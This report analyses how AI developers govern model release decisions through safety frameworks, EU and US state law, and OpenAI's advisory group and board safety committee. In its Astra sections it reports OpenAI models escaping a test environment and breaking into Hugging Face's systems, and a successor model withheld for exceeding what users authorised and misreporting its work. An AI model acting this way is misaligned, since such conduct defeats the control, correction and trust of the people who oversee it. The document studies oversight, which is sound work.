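# Committee structures for release and deployment decisions at AI developers

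## Release decisions and the bodies that take part in them

A release decision is a developer's decision to let more people use an AI model or to let the model work with more freedom. The most familiar example is the public launch of a new chatbot, but giving an unreleased model to the company's own engineers, opening it to a few customers, or connecting a model already on sale to new tools also requires a release decision. At a large developer, staff usually test the model, senior people review the results, an executive is accountable for the outcome, and directors oversee that executive.

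An AI developer has a conflict of interest in release decisions because it both judges the danger and earns the revenue, often with competitors close behind. Committees and risk officers are an attempt to partly separate those two roles within the company.

### Where a developer can hold a model back

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they contain what the model has learned. Whether a developer can withdraw a release depends mostly on who has a copy of the weights.

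The earliest point of control is the decision whether to continue training. A developer can stop a training run, keep a saved copy and resume months later, so a pause delays the work and leaves hardware idle but rules out no later options. Somebody could already steal the weights at this stage, so the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets security duties that apply throughout a model's life, including before launch. Companies can sign the Code to show compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

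Internal deployment, the next stage, is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems. The developer can switch off this access in minutes, but it cannot so easily undo the work the model has already done, such as software now running in its products or data used to train a successor. In the worst case, a model with wide access to sensitive assets manipulates the training or deployment of later systems. Anthropic added this risk category, "high-stakes sabotage", in February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

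Under limited access, selected outsiders use the model through the developer's servers. The developer can monitor their use, admit more users if nothing goes wrong, and close accounts if something does. Public launch opens the same servers to everyone. The developer can still technically withdraw the model, and Samwald and colleagues list withdrawal and recall among the steps a company must take when the risk turns out to be unacceptable. Withdrawal is much harder commercially at this stage because other businesses have built on the model, and it doesn't erase what users have already learned from it.

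A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Once people have downloaded them, they can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its refusals. The developer can delete its own download page but not those copies. Under the European Code, a signatory's security duties for a model end when it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, because published weights can no longer be protected.

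A body that reviews only public launches acts too late on risks that arise inside the company. If it also treats the publication of a model's weights as just another launch, it gives up any chance of correcting a mistake. Even after launch, a signatory of the Code may have to revise its risk assessment if it materially changes a model's abilities or use, through more training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the change is deliberate and will reach customers, the signatory must complete the new assessment before it does.

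### Safety frameworks, thresholds and residual risk

Most leading developers have written down in advance how they will make release and deployment decisions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, which sets out the safeguards that different capabilities require and who decides. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with similar policies.

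Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger extra safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A tier 1 model offers little more help than a search engine, or gives minor help to people who are already experts. A tier 2 model can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. A tier 3 model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering of a biological one without human intervention.

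Suppose a new model answers laboratory troubleshooting questions about as well as a specialist. The testers do not know whether this would enable a novice to do real bench work, but they cannot rule it out, and OpenAI has treated the threshold as crossed in such cases. The company then trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters questions and answers, and perhaps reserves the most detailed biology help for laboratories it has vetted. A determined user may still find a wording that gets past the filter. The danger that remains after these safeguards, weighed by how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, is the residual risk. If it is above the level OpenAI accepts, the company's stated rule is not to deploy the model until further safeguards bring it down.

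Residual risk depends on the model, its safeguards and how it is released. Suppose a company offers a model only to vetted laboratories and runs a filter on its own servers. If it then publishes the weights, people can run the model without the filter, and vetting no longer limits who can use it. A committee that has approved a model for one audience has therefore learned less than it might think about the risk of releasing it to another.

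The measurements are also uncertain. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to build in a safety margin because a model may gain abilities after the assessment, the testers may have failed to draw out all that it can do, and people may get round the safeguards. OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Somebody therefore has to look at mixed results and decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

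A company can also rewrite its own framework, so the people who can amend it hold some of the power over releases. Anthropic's original policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, but the February 2026 version dropped that language. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better than keeping a promise the company would not honour in practice.

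### The layers of decision

The work usually passes upward through several layers, though companies merge some of them and skip others.

The testing team is at the bottom of the structure. Its members try to find the most dangerous things the model can do, which takes skill because a clumsy test can make a capable model look harmless. They also try to get past the model's safeguards. They produce scores, test transcripts and a written assessment.

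An executive review group of senior staff reads that assessment, questions it and recommends a decision to management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example. The accountable executive, who may be the chief executive or a delegate, then makes the decision and answers for it.

The board of directors oversees management, and in a large company it delegates defined parts of that oversight to committees. A board committee on safety or risk may have one of several levels of authority, which an organisation chart does not distinguish. It may only receive reports after the event. It may also hold an approval right, meaning that a release cannot go ahead until the committee approves it, or stop power, meaning that the committee can halt a release that would otherwise go ahead.

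The outermost layer consists of bodies outside the company: independent evaluators who test a model before launch, auditors, and government offices. They supply evidence and can embarrass or penalise a developer, but under the laws discussed below a developer does not need their approval before a release. A signatory of the European Code gives its risk report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, or in some circumstances up to 15 business days later. California requires a developer to publish its report before or at launch.

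The more authority a body has over a release, the less detail it sees about the testing. The testers have read the transcripts, the review group has a report, and the directors may have a few pages. Many of the problems in committee structures arise from this mismatch between information and authority.

### The three lines model

The three lines model is the standard way to divide this labour at large companies in older industries, especially banks. Operating teams own the risks their work creates, a separate function challenges those teams, and internal audit, which belongs to neither group, checks both and reports to the board.

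At an AI developer, the first line consists of the research and product teams that train and ship models, and the engineers who build the safeguards. The second line is a risk function under a risk officer, who sets the assessment method, tests the first line's claims and objects to any that do not hold up. The third line is an internal audit team, which checks whether the other two did what the framework requires. Its auditors would check whether the tests took place as described, whether the review group saw the results before making its recommendation, and whether the documented safeguards were running on launch day. They would not assess whether a model can help make a pathogen.

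The fit is imperfect for the testing team and the chief executive. The people who can get the most out of a new model tend to work in research, close to those who trained it, and if they report to the head of research, they are first line, whatever their team is called. The chief executive manages both the people who want to ship and the people whose job is to object, so the lines are not separate at that level. Only the directors are above the chief executive, which is the best argument for giving a board committee substantive work.

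### The European Code of Practice

The division of labour in the European Code is close to the three lines model. Under Measure 8.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory must define responsibilities for "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, and divide these responsibilities across the levels of its organisation. Samwald and colleagues name four responsibilities. The table follows the Code except for its last column, which is an interpretation.

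| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | Above the lines |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product, and managers below them | First line |
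| Support and monitoring | Supporting and monitoring the risk process, including conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | Second line |
| Assurance | Reporting to the board on whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside help as appropriate | Third line |

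A company must allocate the responsibilities in a way that suits it. Following the table satisfies this duty but is optional. Small and medium-sized firms get a lighter version, in which a single board member can be responsible for oversight.

The third row constrains companies most. A company that wants the benefit of the presumption cannot let its head of research also serve as its risk officer. Risk assessment is in the same row, so the testing team's reporting line comes into question too. Measure 8.2 adds that the people with these responsibilities must have adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power would be an unusual requirement in a bank, but an AI developer's risk function cannot test much if it has to wait for product teams to finish with the hardware.

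Under the Code, a signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, but no measure specifies who must make that determination. The board committee oversees the process and need not vote on any model. In its report on each model, the company must tell the AI Office how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders' views informed the decision.

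The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted as adequate for showing compliance with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations, which have applied since 2 August 2025, and show its compliance some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce these obligations, by demanding information or access or ordering a recall, was to start a year later. The July 2025 notice reposted as AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives models already on the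 market in August 2025 a second year of grace, until August 2027.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The American state laws contain far less about structure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework.

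California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, three of which concern governance. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure all this happens, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the controls on it. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Without the reference to internal use, a company could run a dangerous model in-house without triggering the review.

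The law does not mention a committee, a risk officer or a separation of roles. A developer could comply with a framework under which the chief executive decides alone. But a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, in a case that only the state's attorney general can bring. If the framework gives a board committee a right of approval, skipping the committee is therefore unlawful. This also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to break. A company can amend its framework, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

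One provision gives directors a source of information that management does not write. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. At least once a quarter, developers must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, except anyone whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed an overhaul on 27 March 2026 that closely follows the Californian statute, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governance duties in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) match California's almost word for word, except that a developer must describe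 "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The act has no counterpart to California's anonymous channel. It creates a dedicated office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules, so more specific requirements could follow without a new statute.

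New York has already opened its registration portal. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits of safety compliance. These audits would introduce an outside check that neither California nor New York requires.

Congress could still limit state AI laws. The Trump administration has opposed these laws by executive order since December 2025, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the federal attempts to override them so far is a statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 to let stricter state laws stand.

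## The power to advise, decide or stop a release

A committee's effect on a launch depends on its powers as well as its view of the test results. If a committee has an approval right, a release cannot go ahead until it agrees, while a committee with stop power can halt a release. A committee with only advisory power has a right to be heard but cannot bind the decision-maker. Someone with higher authority may be able to override a committee by going ahead against its objection or advice.

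People often use the word "veto" for both approval rights and stop power, but the two differ in what happens if the committee says nothing. If the committee's meeting is cancelled the day before a planned model launch, the launch has to wait if it needs the committee's approval, but can go ahead if the committee only has the power to stop it.

| Power | If the body says nothing | If the body says no |
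|---|---|---|
| Advisory power | The launch goes ahead | The decision-maker may launch anyway |
| Approval right | The launch waits | The launch waits, unless someone can override |
| Stop power | The launch goes ahead | The launch stops, unless someone can override |

Under an approval right, management has to bring its case to the committee, and missing evidence counts against the launch. A committee with stop power has to find the problem itself, call a meeting and act against colleagues who have already committed to a date. Procedural details can turn an approval right into stop power, for example if the company treats five working days of silence from the committee as consent.

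The rules for overriding a committee vary just as much. A chief executive who must give the board written reasons for an override will overrule the committee less often than one who can proceed without giving any.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts who advised the company. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice and agreed not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In spring 2022 the board considered a small pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers, and voted eight to four against it.

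Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a plan that went well beyond the pilot the board had just rejected. Before the announcement, board members had urged the company to pull back. Within days Axon paused the project, and nine members of the board resigned.

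The board knew about the plan and a clear majority opposed it, but it had no power to make Axon wait. The resignations had some influence, but Axon announced its pause just before they became public and amid wide criticism, so it is hard to say how much the board contributed. Members can also use resignation only once, because those who leave don't see the next proposal.

### Who has the last word at other developers

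At most large AI developers the last word belongs to management. The table shows the position in frameworks that five companies published in 2025.

| Developer | Who has the last word on a release |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, which must find the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough) adequate before general release |
| Microsoft | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates |
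| Amazon | Senior leadership, after reviewing the safety evaluation |
| Meta | A leadership team, which can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to an approval right, because a release cannot go ahead until the body is satisfied. The value of this check depends on who sits on the body. If the executives who want to release the model also judge the safety case, management is approving its own release. Anthropic has a named risk officer who takes part in approvals, which raises separate questions about independence.

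### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI has the most layered arrangement of these companies, and outsiders know the most about how it has worked in practice.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from across the company. Before a release, it receives a report on what the model can do and, if the model has reached a capability threshold, another on the safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose different release conditions. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

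The recommendation goes to the chief executive, or a person they designate, who accepts any residual risk and makes the final decision. OpenAI says explicitly that leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". The group therefore cannot hold up a launch by objecting or by taking its time.

That makes the group advisory on releases, but it has more power over the earlier steps. It decides whether a borderline model falls under the framework, approves the threat models, which describe how a given harm could come about, and determines whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the more dangerous "Critical" level needs them during development too. A chief executive who wanted to launch over the group's objection would have to override a recorded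 finding that the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, so an override would probably not stay secret inside the company.

The group's weak point is how its members are appointed. Leadership picks the members and the chair, members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. A chief executive who finds a member too obstructive can replace them when their term ends.

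### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors and sits above management. Its role in the 2025 framework was fairly modest. It could follow the process, review decisions and demand reports, while the full board could reverse a decision or order a different course.

The committee gained firmer legal backing in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the change. They obtained 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical report by staff of two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. Three of these concessions bear directly on releases:

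- The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and has a contractual approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require measures to reduce risk, up to and including a halt to a model's release.
- When the company's own directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.

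The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, published in The Independent) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as requesting that a release be delayed until certain safeguards are in place.

On paper, the committee has both an approval right and the power to stop a release, but it is unclear which governs an ordinary launch. If the approval right covers every release, the committee must approve each model before it goes out, but if it covers only a narrower class of "actions", a model can go out unless the committee stops it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract nor its interpretation of "safety and security".

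The best evidence on how the powers work is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many times for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed models, and that management had not pushed back. Six months earlier, Kolter had declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing confidentiality.

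This is good evidence that the committee has some effect, because Kolter gave it in court and it includes a number that OpenAI had not previously disclosed. The mention of a final review also suggests that launches wait for the committee, which would give it a right of approval in practice. But Kolter spoke of requests, which a purely advisory body can also make. Management has apparently never refused one, so outsiders don't know what would happen if it did. OpenAI also has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, or for how long.

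The committee's control over the rules is also in some doubt. In a 2024 update on its safety practices, OpenAI promised an integrated framework for model launches that the committee would approve. Under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides on them.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

A harder case for the arrangement arose in August 2026. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding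 to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations received access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a small group of testers. The Trump administration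 had reviewed the model in advance. That review was voluntary, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* explains, so the government had advisory power at most.

The launch came exactly four weeks after the alarm. In both posts, OpenAI used "we" for every judgement and did not name the person or body that made it. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or a delegate would have made the final decision after receiving the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

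The Safety and Security Committee's role is harder to establish. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI launches new models such as Astra, but reports no vote, conditions or delay in Astra's case. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's request for Kolter's views on them. The committee may have examined Astra closely and approved it, but no public evidence shows that it did.

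Astra also exposed a gap in the standard any committee would have had to apply. For Critical models, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written that standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore improvised the safeguards for Astra when it should have drawn them from a standard set in advance.

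OpenAI replies that it used the framework as intended, by noticing that the threshold was approaching, stopping the work that fell short of the new controls, and strengthening and testing the protections before launch. On 18 August it also promised to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that promise and an estimate that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

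Both accounts can be true. The company slowed down at real expense, and it wrote the test after seeing the model that would have to pass it. The timing of the test matters more for a committee, because directors are in a much stronger position to refuse a release if they can point to a standard agreed a year earlier than if they have only their own unease to set against the launch team's confidence.

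### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traces the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more persistent in finishing its tasks but fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reports described the model as more deceptive than its predecessors.

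Jain is the only person the coverage links to the decision. Neither Beaumont, ITPro nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the Safety and Security Committee. Jain announced and defended the decision but may not have made it. The formal power lay with the chief executive or a delegate, and the committee could have been involved without anyone mentioning it.

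The available evidence suggests that safety staff won an argument inside management. That is encouraging in one way, since a company needs its directors less if its managers will hold back a flawed model. But the timing makes the motive harder to judge. OpenAI made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. But AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, under growing pressure over the misuse of their models, so a public display of caution had some value.

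### Does the power to stop a release amount to control?

Kolter's committee can halt a launch, but it controls launches only if it hears about problems in time, can judge the evidence, can withstand the consequences of refusing, and cannot be bypassed.

### Hearing about the problem in time

Under the agreement with California, Kolter may attend all meetings of the company's board and see the information the board receives about safety decisions. The right is broad, but it doesn't give him access to information that management hasn't shared with the board.

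Launches are the easier case for a committee because each has a date, a set of reports and a team that wants an answer. OpenAI published its concerns about Astra within a day of identifying them, so the committee had four weeks' notice even if it first learned of the problem from press reports.

Problems during training or testing follow no such schedule, and the power to stop work is of little use to a body that learns of an incident when the public does. OpenAI staff noticed odd behaviour by the company's agents weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and decided at one point that they did not need to stop the evaluation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures. OpenAI responded that the committee would oversee the investigation, which gives it a role after the event.

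### Judging the evidence

The committee's members are part-time directors. The agreements oblige the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone works full-time on overseeing the company. It also cites the trial testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit's board and the company's. He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

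The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's oversight role. Taylor's answer can be read more charitably, because the question was whether the nonprofit had staff doing safety research, and a board committee doesn't need to do its own research. Either way, the practical worry is that without its own analysts, the committee sees evidence that the company has selected and framed.

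A defender could reply that directors can judge the tests without repeating them. They can ask awkward questions and withhold their consent until they get good answers, as Kolter described. The committee also has members able to ask those questions, including Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI under human control, who joined in September 2026.

The strength of this reply depends on which power the committee holds. If the committee must approve a launch, a director who does not understand the evidence can say so, and the launch waits. If it can only stop a launch, the same director has to make a case for intervening, and a committee that is merely confused will let the release go ahead. The unpublished contract therefore matters a good deal.

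The committee's proceedings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how well it judges. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". At present it would be hard to judge the committee by that standard, favourably or unfavourably.

### Bearing the cost of refusing

A director who votes to delay a release while a competitor carries on may lose customers to a model that is no safer. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the divergence threatened to put them on different release schedules.

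The agreements exclude shareholders' financial interests from decisions on safety and security. This rule is much easier to enforce against a director who cites money as the reason than against one who simply finds the optimistic reading of the evidence more convincing. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, whose meetings Kolter and Christiano attend only as observers.

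Safety rules can also let competition influence release decisions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. Even so, if a committee still opposes a release after a rival has launched, management may cite the framework to argue that a lower standard now applies.

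The record so far is better than a cynic would predict. Management accepted two formal delays without protest, slowed Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But all of these decisions were postponements or began as such, and a postponement is the easiest refusal for a company to accept because it loses only some weeks and keeps the model. The committee is not publicly known to have told OpenAI that it may never release a model on which the company has already spent heavily. The committee's claim to control releases depends on whether it could enforce such a decision, and the two delays provide little evidence about that.

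### Routes round the committee

The widest gap concerns internal use. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra inside the company, and ITPro notes that most of the year's incidents with OpenAI's agents arose in internal evaluations, not from customers' use. Jain also distinguished between the two settings, saying that the company wants development to be safe everywhere but applies an "extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users.

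The committee's authority may extend beyond releases to internal work. Its remit under the 2025 agreements covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and the OpenAI Foundation describes it as governing safety and security practices "across all of OpenAI". But there is no public example of the committee exercising authority over such work. The delays Kolter described in his testimony concerned models on their way to release.

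Staged access can also reduce how much of a release a committee's approval covers. Astra went first to selected organisations and then to paying customers, while its strongest cybersecurity functions were handled separately. Each step was a separate release decision. If a committee approves the first step and management decides the rest, the committee has approved only the smallest release.

Some updates can also skip review under OpenAI's framework, which covers every frontier model the company plans to release but covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. That test can miss other kinds of problems. Jain's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's conduct rather than a new dangerous ability, so a reviewer who looked only for crossed thresholds might have approved it.

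Both the Preparedness Framework and the company can change. Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain call it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework and object that it applies mainly to models released outside the company. California can fine OpenAI for breaching the new framework, but much of the stricter content in the older one remains voluntary. OpenAI says in the new document that the two frameworks work together, and that it will keep using the older one where its practices go beyond the law. The committee's powers are based on a contract and on the agreements with the attorneys general. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that the committee would keep these powers if the company sold shares to the public.

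They have also asked OpenAI to publish the wording of the approval right, the nonprofit board's written consent setting out the committee's authority, and a record of each time the committee has delayed a release or required safeguards. The wording of the approval right would show whether OpenAI has to hold a launch when the committee says nothing.

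## Who chairs the committee and who sits on it

An approval right is a weak check if the people who hold it want the launch as much as management does or can't follow the evidence. Companies usually respond to this worry by calling a committee's members independent. The word can mean four things, and a person can easily be independent in one sense but not the others.

The most familiar kind of independence is independence from management. A member who reports to the chief executive will find it hard to vote against a launch that the chief executive has already announced. Anthropic once said its board provided independent judgement on safety decisions because its members had not worked on the plans. Critics pointed out that the board then consisted of two of the company's executives, an investor and one other director.

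A member is financially independent if a launch does not make them richer. An investor's representative may never have met the product team but still own shares whose price depends on the next model. Anthropic noted in 2023, when explaining its own structure, that companies often pay directors in shares. A director with no job at the company can therefore still have a lot of money at stake.

Members also need protection from being replaced by people who want the launch. OpenAI's directors seemed to have it in November 2023, because they sat on a nonprofit's board and had no duty to shareholders. They fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff brought him back, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. An independent review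 attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Still, the episode showed that people with no legal power to remove directors may be able to force them out.

Finally, members need independent judgement, meaning enough expertise to tell a weak test from a strong one without asking the team that ran it. A retired judge who owns no shares in the developer and reports to no one there is independent in every other way, but still has to rely on staff to tell them whether a biology test was hard enough.

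It is hard to find people who are both independent of AI developers and able to judge the tests. Most people who can judge the tests have worked at an AI developer, and many still own shares in one or hope to work there again. A company that insists on complete independence will end up with members who know less. A committee can partly solve this by combining members with different backgrounds, but that doesn't help with the choice of chair, since only one person holds the role.

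### What the chair controls

A chair usually has one vote, like other members, and has most of their influence before the vote. Suppose a company plans to launch a model, and one of its testers thinks the safeguards fail too often.

The chair sets the agenda and can list a launch either as a decision for the committee or as an update. Members can only argue about problems they know of, so if the chair thinks the agenda is just for public launches, the committee may never discuss the model's use inside the company.

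The chair also picks the date of the meeting. By Wednesday evening the company has booked the advertising and told its customers, so an objection is far more disruptive than it would have been two weeks earlier. A chair who favours the launch will hold the meeting early if the launch needs the committee's approval, but will put it off if the launch goes ahead unless the committee stops it.

The chair may invite only the head of testing to present the team's overall view, or may also invite the tester who disagrees with it. The order of speaking matters too, because a junior employee needs some courage to say that the model is not ready after the chief executive has said it is.

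The chair normally has the most say over what the minutes record. An auditor can check a specific entry, such as one recording that the committee agreed on condition that engineers fix the filter by Wednesday, with two members voting against. If the minutes record only that the committee "discussed safeguards", nobody can later establish whether it objected.

A committee chair can delay a launch without calling a vote. Zico Kolter's committee at OpenAI has delayed models this way by asking for more data.

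### Three possible chairs

The chief executive knows the model, the schedule and the competition better than any outsider, and can order a fix during the meeting. This makes the chief executive a reasonable chair for an executive review group, which exists to advise management. The chief executive is much less suited to chairing a board committee. Where the chief executive makes the final decision on releases, as at OpenAI, the committee would be reviewing its own chair's decision, and most of its witnesses would be the chair's subordinates.

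An independent director has legal authority over management and, together with the rest of the board, can replace the chief executive. But independent directors usually have another job and often come from another industry.

An outside technical expert can interpret the test results without help. But an expert who is not a director has only the authority the company grants, and the company can withdraw it. Experts may also have ties to the company through research grants, consulting or former students who work there. A company can avoid the authority problem by making the expert a director, as OpenAI did with Kolter, but few people have both the technical knowledge and the standing for the job.

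### The argument for an independent chair

If a company can find only one person who is independent of management and has no money at stake, that person should chair the committee. On a committee of five, the other four can outvote a member who is biased in favour of a launch, but a biased chair could keep an unfavourable test result from reaching them. American rules require large banks to have an independent director chair their risk committee.

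Critics object that an outside chair would know less than the chief executive, who can see at once which of forty test results is surprising. An outsider may spend the meeting on the wrong one. The usual reply is that the chief executive can attend and explain the results without running the meeting. This works well if the chair is an expert, but less well if the chair is a generalist, who will tend to build the agenda from items management suggests and so leave management in control of it. Expertise therefore matters more in the chair than in any other member.

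The chair's limited time is a bigger problem. Within ten weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with the Hugging Face break-in, the alarm over Astra and two major release decisions. Kolter, who chairs its committee, also runs a university department. A company can appoint a deputy, give the committee its own staff or pay the chair for more days, but a chair who earns most of their income from the company is no longer financially independent. A fixed fee, agreed in advance and unrelated to the share price, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

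The last objection is that an independent chair blurs accountability. If a launch goes badly, the chief executive and the committee can blame each other, since the committee cleared the launch and the chief executive decided to go ahead. The company can prevent most of this by recording the two decisions separately. The chief executive then answers for launching, and the committee answers for the conditions it set and for accepting the evidence that the company had met them. Accountability is also clear when the chief executive chairs the committee, but only because nobody else has made a separate decision.

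### Size, expertise and voting

Several technology companies have set up AI ethics boards, many of them made up of outsiders, and their experience is useful for committees with more power. In 2023 these boards had between 5 and 22 members. A larger board can handle more cases and include more kinds of expertise, but its discussions tend to be less productive and its members find it harder to agree. On a small board, one member's conflict of interest matters more. It is sensible for the number of members to grow with the number of cases.

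Most boards need technical, legal and ethical expertise, and members whom outsiders will accept. Google closed its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, following protests over its members.

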